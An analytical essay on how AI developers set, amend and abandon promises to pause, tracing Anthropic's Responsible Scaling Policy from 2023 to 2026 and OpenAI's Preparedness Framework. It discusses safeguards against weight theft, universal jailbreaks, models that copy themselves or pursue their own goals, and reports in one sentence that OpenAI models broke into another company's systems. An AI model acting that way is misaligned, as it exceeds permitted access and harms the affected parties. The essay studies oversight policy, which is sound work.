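# Abandonment conditions set in advance: when AI developers and research organisations keep to them

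## What an abandonment condition is and why it is hard to keep

An abandonment condition states, before anyone knows the outcome, what finding will make an organisation pause or end a plan. A drug company may agree to halt a trial if patients on the new drug die more often than patients on the old one. A legislature may require a weapons programme to end if its cost rises past a set limit. Since 2023, several developers of advanced AI have published similar conditions, naming the dangerous abilities that would make them delay a model's release or stop building more capable models.

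Such a condition is easy to write but can be very hard to act on, because the bad news tends to arrive after the organisation has spent most of the money, hired the staff and told the public what to expect. Some organisations stop anyway, and whether they do depends partly on how they wrote the condition and partly on who can hold them to it.

### The five parts

A complete condition has five parts:

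- a trigger, the measurable finding or event that puts the condition into effect;
- a measurement, the test or count that shows whether the trigger has occurred;
- a person or body that reads the measurement and decides;
- a required action, such as a pause;
- an amendment rule, the procedure for changing any of the other four.

An if-then commitment is an AI developer's promise to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular capability, and to delay deployment or development if the safeguards are not ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, works through an example. Karnofsky had helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and he joined the AI developer Anthropic in January 2025.

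The trigger in his example (he calls it a tripwire) is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage. He pictures someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and he suggests that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. The developer may release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can.

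It is hard to measure whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The most direct test would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produce one, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty or, far more cheaply, quiz the model on biology and chemistry. A poor score on an easy quiz is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has the capability. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest the capability is near. Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that the thresholds in developers' policies left a lot of room for interpretation. He proposed pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that can be run in practice. If a model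 passes it, no practical test remains that could show the model lacks the capability, so the developer should act as though the model may well have it.

The example covers who decides and how the condition can be amended in less detail. Two of the company policies Karnofsky reviewed involved the board of directors or the wider staff in key decisions. He expected the scheme to need outside auditors and regulation in the long run.

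If-then commitments have since become common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as a key part of safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers set out which capabilities require which safeguards. The promise to stop is often the weakest part of these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers and found that most had no clear, binding commitment to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient. Eight of the twelve scored 25% or less on that item.

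"Stopping" can mean a pause, a termination or a change of direction. A pause ends once the organisation meets stated requirements, while a termination has no planned restart. In a change of direction, the organisation drops a goal or a method but keeps the team and budget at work on something else. Karnofsky's example calls for a pause, which is only as definite as the requirements for ending it. If nobody knows how to meet those requirements, the promised pause is close to a termination, and the organisation will lose nearly as much by keeping its promise.

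### When going on is worth it

Leave promises aside for a moment and consider an organisation halfway through a project. It should go on if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost still to come:

p × V > C

Suppose an organisation has spent 60 on a project that needs another 30 to finish and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The organisation should stop once the chance of success drops below 30%, because the expected return is then less than the 30 left to spend. At a 20% chance, stopping leaves the organisation 60 down, while continuing leaves it 70 down on average (60 plus 30, less an expected 20). At a 40% chance, continuing leaves it 50 down on average, which is better than stopping. Economists call the 60 already spent a sunk cost. It is part of the total whether the organisation stops or continues, so it cannot change which option is better.

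The same arithmetic can also justify continuing. At the outset, with the full cost of 90 still to be spent, this project needed a 90% chance of success to be worth starting. Once 60 has been spent, a 30% chance is enough to justify finishing it. Because the required chance falls as money is spent, an organisation can be right to finish a project it was wrong to start, and a manager who argues that the team is nearly there is sometimes correct. A condition that demands the same chance of success throughout will therefore be too lax early on or too strict near the end.

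The 30 has to include every loss from continuing, including what the money and people might have earned elsewhere and any harm to outsiders, which matters most for dangerous technology. If the project above carries an expected harm of 20 to other people, its chance of success has to exceed 50% before continuing is worthwhile for everyone taken together. If the organisation ignores that harm, its own threshold is still 30%, so at a 40% chance its managers would continue even though the public would want them to stop. Much of the demand for abandonment conditions comes from this difference between the two thresholds.

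People also depart from the rule by mistake. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is already responsible for it. Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry, *Escalation of Commitment*, confines the term to cases where objective evidence shows that going on is unwise, so sticking with a troubled project that still passes the test does not count. They write that people escalate because they want to justify the original choice to themselves, notice the evidence that favours it, take risks to avoid locking in a loss, and fear looking inconsistent to others. Psychologists have produced the effect in the laboratory, and there is also field evidence from banking, where a change of executives significantly predicts that a bank will retreat from its problem loans. Kelly and Milkman therefore advise handing the decision about further money to someone who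 did not make the first one, advice that applies to the choice of who decides under an abandonment condition.

### Why the best plan changes when the trigger arrives

Even unbiased managers would have trouble keeping some conditions. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will be made in the same way. They showed that the best plan overall often fails this requirement, a problem economists now call time inconsistency.

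One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, and if people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, it makes sense to protect them. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents pose a similar problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it.

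The general argument needs only two periods. In each, the government chooses a policy and the public makes a decision, and the public's first decision depends on the policy it expects in the second period. A government planning everything at the start chooses the second policy by considering its direct effect, its effect through the public's second decision, and its effect through the public's first decision. By the second period, the public has already made its first decision, so the government no longer has to consider that last effect. A different policy is now best, even though neither the government nor the public is short-sighted or has changed its goals. The original plan remains best only if the public's first decision never depended on the later policy, or if that decision made no difference to the result.

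A promise to stop has the same structure. Suppose the promise wins an organisation trust worth 40 from investors, recruits and regulators who would otherwise hold back. Suppose also that the trigger has a one in four chance of occurring, and that the organisation would then lose 50 by stopping. Beforehand, the promise is worth making, because the gain of 40 exceeds the expected loss of 12.5. Once the trigger occurs, the organisation has already gained the trust, so stopping would bring only a loss of 50 and no further gain. Even an organisation that promised sincerely now has a reason to break its promise, and outsiders who can work this out have a reason to doubt it from the beginning.

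The remedy is to set a penalty in advance for breaking the condition. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a man who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying so will not persuade the seller. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he has good reason to refuse it. Schelling also noted that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so the penalty binds him only while the third party has no reason to waive it.

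Schelling wrote mostly about how people bind themselves against an opponent in bargaining, but he also discussed promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Where the law cannot help, he thought, agreements hold because each side expects future dealings to be worth more than the gain from cheating now. A voluntary policy addressed to the public gives few people the power to sue, so it depends heavily on this expectation of future dealings.

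### A test of credibility

A credible condition is one that informed outsiders have good reason to expect the organisation to act on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, sets out two ways to make a commitment believable. A government can send signals that would be too costly for an insincere one, or it can remove the tempting option altogether. Organisations can rarely remove the option of going on, so for them the question is usually one of cost, and a simple test captures most of it. The organisation will keep the condition if

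chance of detection × loss from breaking it > gain from going on

Suppose an organisation would gain 50 by continuing after its abandonment condition is met, and would lose 200 if outsiders noticed the breach. If the chance of their noticing is 20%, the expected loss is 40, so the organisation continues. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 100, so it stops. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 25%.

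The chance of detection that matters is the chance of detecting the least visible way of breaking the promise. Few organisations will announce that the trigger has occurred and then carry on. It is much easier to choose a gentler test or to read an ambiguous result as a negative. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's own argument that the earlier version of its safety framework gave it a reason not to declare higher thresholds crossed, since doing so would bring on very costly safeguards or even a pause. Making the required action harsher therefore gives an organisation more reason not to find that the trigger has occurred. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgment as possible and tying a commitment to things that others can observe. He cited an American aid agency that said in 1950 it would give larger allotments to European countries with sound policies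 and smaller ones to the rest. The agency had never fixed the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the plan was not believed.

A free right to amend reduces the other term, the loss. An organisation that rewrites its rule a month before it would have broken it has revised a policy, and can give reasons, instead of breaking its word. Suppose the embarrassment of an open revision is a loss of 40 instead of 200. The organisation then goes on even if every outsider notices, because a certain loss of 40 is still less than the gain of 50. Monitoring cannot make an organisation keep the condition once the loss is smaller than the gain.

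Outsiders may not notice either when a developer weakens a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The share is just under half if new commitments are counted. Where a developer published an account of its revision, 64% of material changes could not be properly identified from it, and weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The 64% falls to 30% if naming the general class of change counts as identifying it. The new texts were public in each case, but a reader who relied on the developer's summary would have missed many of the changes. These figures cover commitments of every kind, including security and disclosure, so they do not measure how often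 developers drop promises to stop. Language models also did much of the coding, and no person independent of Zhu checked it.

Some people conclude that a freely amendable condition is no commitment at all. When Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, a reader responding to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's defence of the change, objected that nobody has committed to pausing if they can alter the commitment at any time. Another reader called it misleading to present the change as the natural growth of a living document, and Karnofsky replied that people should expect a wholly new kind of risk management framework to change dramatically. The credibility test suggests a position between the first reader's view and Karnofsky's. An organisation with a right to amend its condition still loses something by dropping it, since people do get angry,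 but how much it loses depends on how persuasive the reasons it writes sound at the time.

### The case against binding early

Karnofsky's side of this argument deserves consideration because stopping by mistake also does harm. In the earlier example, the project has a value of 100 and 30 left to spend. If the trigger is right, the true chance of success is 10%, and stopping saves 20. If it is a false alarm, the true chance is 60%, and stopping loses 30. Always stopping when the trigger fires is therefore better than continuing only if the trigger is right more than 60% of the time. If continuing in the bad case would also do 100 of damage to outsiders, a correct stop saves 120, and the trigger needs to be right only more than 20% of the time. The case for a rigid rule is thus much stronger for catastrophic risks than for ordinary commercial ones, but it still depends on how accurate the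 trigger is.

People who set an abandonment condition early must do so before they know how strict it needs to be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical paper on slowing AI development, describes a regulator that must commit before knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator's promise is a guarantee only if it holds at every level of productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. A rule strict enough for the worst of those cases will be stricter than necessary in most of the others.

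Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its writers foresaw the future well, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He now thinks such commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable will do only what it literally says, and this takes effort away from more useful work. He also describes a wide grey zone in which a developer can no longer show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high, which leaves no good place to set a single threshold.

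This objection can be partly answered, because a rule can take account of new information. The people who write it can make the action depend on things they expect to observe later, and Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules allows for this. But they cannot provide for a development that nobody thought of, so an organisation needs some power to amend the rule. The practical question is what disadvantages come with using that power.

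An escape clause, which lets an organisation continue even though the trigger has occurred, is an attempt to foresee one such exception. In his 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggested one for AI developers, under which a company could stop adhering to its commitments if a rival that ignored them was "close to building more capable models than ours." He reasoned that a careful developer might otherwise halt while careless ones pressed ahead, leaving the world no safer. Under METR's stricter version, which Karnofsky quotes in his 2026 post, the developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

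The short version does much worse than METR's on the credibility test, because a developer can invoke it by pointing to a competitor, and in a close race there is nearly always one. METR's wording is harder to invoke because the developer would have to tell a government that its product is dangerous, which few companies would want to do. Karnofsky now thinks that wording expected too much of the tests, which have not produced the clear evidence of danger that such an announcement would need.

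## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, and the first version included an explicit promise to pause. Over the next two and a half years, the company widened the exceptions to that promise, activated its first set of stricter safeguards, and then withdrew the promise in February 2026. Every version of the policy is public, so readers can check the company's and its critics' current claims about the promise against its wording at the time.

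### The 2023 promise

The first version of Anthropic's (2023) *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 19 September 2023, sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Models at the time, such as Claude 2, were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic had to put security measures in place before training an ASL-3 model, and further protections before deploying one.

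Anthropic wrote that this scheme committed it to stop scaling, or to hold back releases, whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety requirements of the relevant level. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

The procedure was detailed. Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power) and at least every three months. They would set the tests to give a warning well before the real danger point, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase. Because six is more than four, a model should not be able to pass from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a model set off the warning and the next level's security measures were not ready, the company would pause training and study the risk. What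 happened next depended on the findings:

- If the tests had been too cautious, the company would write new ones and amend the policy before it resumed training.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights at once, and executives would consider deleting them.

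Other passages made the promise look serious. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it added that danger from other companies' language models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help in the defence. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of a policy that it was adopting unilaterally.

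The rule for amending the policy was looser. The board could change any part of it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the policy, provided the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level.

### A wider escape clause

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking of compliance and a more flexible policy. It then doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Breaches of an exact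 rule are easy to see, so an organisation that keeps committing minor ones has a reason to make the rule less exact.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) followed on 15 October 2024. It was stricter than its predecessor in one important respect, because the company now had to make a positive case that a model was well below each capability threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold. However, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the case was good enough.

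In other respects the new version was more lenient. A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggered stricter safeguards and became a "checkpoint" for further assessment. A pause also came later in the list of responses. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the two executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those also failed, the company would withdraw the model or delete its weights, steps it expected to need only rarely. It still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as that one until the security standard was in place. Anthropic dropped its promise to manage its finances for a pause, and instead promised to rehearse one and to warn internal stakeholders that it might happen.

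The largest change was in a footnote to the amendment rule. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

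The 2023 exception had required a reckless bad actor, an imminent catastrophe and a defensive use for AI. The 2024 exception required only a careless competitor, an excuse Anthropic had rejected in a 2023 footnote for fear of a "race to the bottom". It was also easier to invoke than METR's model clause, because Anthropic did not first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger. Anthropic left the new exception out of the list of notable changes at the end of the document.

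### May 2025: stricter safeguards, slightly narrowed

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each new safety level before it trained models at the level below, so that there would always be a next stopping point. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, saying that thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

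A second amendment, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standard. That standard is meant to protect a model's weights from most thieves, including criminal groups and the company's own employees. The 2024 text made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended the exception to every "sophisticated" insider, so Anthropic no longer had to guard against the employees best placed to steal a model. The amendment defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

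Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft. This is a reasonable argument about novices seeking a weapon, but the timing makes the amendment hard to judge. Anthropic would have made the same change whether it had found the old requirement unnecessary or could not meet it in time. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published on the day of the activation, shows that the company was already being accused of retreat.

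On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the new safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Under the 2024 rule, the safeguards applied if the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold. They included more than 100 security controls, one of which limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, making it slow to copy out something as large as a set of model weights. Separate AI classifiers screened what users typed and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow class of information about weapons.

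Anthropic's early work on its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that this work had begun in anticipation of future models, even though the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the safeguards. Because they were ready in time, Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaching the policy, so the episode provides little evidence about whether it would have paused.

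### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI points out that the new version drops this language. It also drops the system of increasingly strict safety levels. The old policy would have required protection against theft of model weights by states at a higher safety level, but the new version makes this a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

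Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that it had originally hoped to apply the safeguards itself when a model crossed a threshold, and to use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. It had known from the start that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time those were needed.

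Anthropic gave three reasons why this had not worked. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, government action had been slow as policy turned towards competitiveness and growth, and one company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND describes the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

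Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also relies on the argument about competition that Karnofsky had used in 2024 to defend escape clauses, that a careful developer's pause achieves little if careless ones continue. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, but concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The 2024 escape clause already allowed for a careless rival, but it did not excuse Anthropic from pausing while it was ahead and no rival was close to the threshold. The argument about competition is weaker in that case, since a leader can stop for a while without losing the lead.

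#### The biological tests

Biology is one area where a trigger can become ambiguous. Under the 2024 policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use a weapon of mass destruction. Staff were to compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that this comparison was hard to make in practice.

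When a model fails a quick test of biological knowledge, that suggests the risk is low, but by 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of these tests. The company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous.

Slow trials can also be out of date by the time they finish. If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a better model every three, there are already three newer models when the results arrive. A reassuring result does not apply to the newer models, and an alarming one arrives after the public has been using the tested model for most of a year.

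The trigger remained useful inside the company even when it was unclear whether a model had crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic could follow its rule that doubt counts as crossing because the required safeguards were practical. Anthropic mainly complains that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The rule would have been much harder to follow at the higher levels, where doubt alone could have started a pause that no safeguard then available could end.

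#### The incentive not to find out

The people who decided whether a model had crossed a threshold also had to answer for the consequences, which Anthropic itself came to see as a flaw. Two cases fit this concern. In May 2025, when its safeguards were nearly ready, Anthropic treated an uncertain result as a crossing. In February 2026 it faced a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross once it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. A crossing would have obliged Anthropic to produce a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic abolished the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy.

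Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. Version 3.0 should also weaken the incentive to avoid declaring a risk high, since Anthropic no longer has to stop when it does so. But because the new version removes most of the consequences of such a declaration, the public gets a more honest assessment with less assurance that Anthropic will act on it.

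### What took its place

The main replacement is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company believes that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends its own decision partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This is stricter in one way than the 2024 arrangement, under which the Trust was only consulted about changes to the policy.

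The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to grade its own progress and to try not to lower a goal just because it missed it. By April 2026 it had met two goals, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. A roadmap like this can keep staff working on safety, but the only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment for the company.

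External review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, after executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Their published opinion could embarrass the company, but they have no power to delay a model. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand a review, and the choice of reviewers has needed its approval, which makes the arrangement more independent. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI nevertheless conclude that for now Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework".

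### The duty to delay that remains

Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, still contains a duty to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two situations in which it applies:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
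- There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In a third situation, where a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company promises a significant effort but not a delay.

Neither duty applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The rewrite also moved the burden of proof. Under the 2024 text, Anthropic had to point to a careless rival to be excused from its safeguards, but now it has to delay only if there is clear evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often not have enough information about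 them.

Both duties also depend on the term "highly capable", which refers only to the automation of AI research. A model that crossed the threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons would trigger neither duty. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise governments on the most likely threats.

The definition of "highly capable" has kept changing. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic had earlier put that rate at roughly a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so two years' progress in one would be about a thousandfold increase (35 × 35 = 1,225). Version 3.1 clarified that the doubling referred to AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 sets two alternative tests. The first is met if the models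 could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if progress has doubled compared with the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In an example where the ordinary rate is ninefold a year, the company would look for about 81-fold.

Under the second test, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI research assistants had only kept progress at its old rate, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Many people would find that case worrying. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That aim is defensible, but the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and both remaining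 duties to delay depend on it.

Since April 2026 the appendix has also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The company describes this in its log of changes as a clarification that it remains free to pause. The statement does not oblige Anthropic to pause, so any evidence that it will do so in such cases must come from its conduct.

### The dispute over the change

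Critics complain that people relied on the promise, that Anthropic benefited from their trust, and that it should now answer for breaking its word. Few argue that it should have kept the promise for its own sake. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that essentially nobody wants a pointless pause because the company once promised it, and he thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it.

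Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind them even if they later wanted to abandon it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied in writing that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence about pausing. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

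Hubinger now answers that he was explaining where the lines were and never claimed that they would not move. This is a fair reading of his own words, because he was answering a complaint about clarity. It is a weaker defence of the company, because readers could reasonably take the 2023 text as a firm promise. The text repeatedly used the word "commit", described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to keep money aside for a pause.

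Karnofsky's reply that everyone should have expected large revisions fits the second version much better than the first. The amendment rule plainly allowed the board to make the change, but the 2023 text led readers to expect incremental changes and reserved any substantial loosening for an emergency involving governments. From October 2024, careful readers could see from the escape clause that the safeguards depended on what competitors did. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after both versions had appeared, had consistently described such commitments as looser, but this does not settle what the company had promised.

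Both men also argue that the policy was always meant to work through regulation. Karnofsky says his earlier writing presented if-then commitments as a step towards government action and usually discussed escape clauses. Hubinger says that the strategy depended on the commitments becoming law, that this is now extremely unlikely, and that the company has therefore turned to transparency. The texts support this argument only in part. Anthropic did hope to influence regulators, and governments have since begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But the 2023 duty to pause applied whether or not any government acted. The first purpose listed in the company's 2026 announcement was to force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching and training models. By its own account, the company achieved this, so the failure of the regulatory plan does not by itself explain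 why it had to drop the duty.

The critics' strongest claim, that a promise one can rewrite is no commitment, goes too far. If Anthropic's account is right, the policy made it build the ASL-3 safeguards sooner and better than it otherwise would have. The promise seems to have influenced the company while it was manageable to keep, but not once the next level looked likely to be very demanding. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, describes the new version as an attempt to find the firm commitments with the most leverage, now that the prospects for policy and coordination are worse than the company expected. Habryka objects that nobody can experiment with firm commitments in this way, because a commitment the company is still trying out is not firm.

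Williams and Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A broken promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. They became more positive as they studied the policy, because they had already thought a pause unlikely, given the escape clause, and because they came to value the new reports and roadmap. They still fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

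Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic, which could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer openness because using the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it was not. That is persuasive, but the comparison leaves out a narrower promise. Anthropic could have kept a duty to delay only at thresholds where it could realistically meet the requirements, and given the Trust a veto over any weakening of that duty. Williams and Freund come close to this when they suggest other unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval before the release of very capable models.

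Outsiders currently have little in writing to hold the company to. Mowshowitz reports that Karnofsky has a document recording when he would favour a unilateral pause, but unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has reached that point. Mowshowitz has publicly committed to saying he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause significantly harms the company.

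## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model, 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. OpenAI's safety framework also required the company to halt development under certain conditions, and in August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have met them. It stopped some of its work, continued the rest, announced a rewrite of the framework and released Astra within a month. Other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in July, and that incident led to separate stops, so it is not easy to tell what the written condition achieved.

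### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. Staff graded each model with and without safeguards. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and only those that scored high or lower with safeguards could be "developed further". The limit on development applied as soon as the company forecast a critical score, but research to make the model safer could continue.

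This left OpenAI free to keep developing a model with critical abilities if safeguards brought the remaining risk down to high. The company called a pause a last resort, but it described an example of one. In the example, staff forecast that a model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, when its training finishes. The chief executive agrees, and the company stops training until the safeguards are good enough. An outside audit then confirms the lower risk score before development continues, assuming OpenAI can find qualified auditors.

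The revised version of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the top two levels. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two tests:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help.
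- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

The first test, in 2023, covered flaws in all software projects. Perhaps no model would ever have passed it, so the revision made the trigger easier to reach.

The required action was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed. An appendix listed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI developers' safety policies, noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

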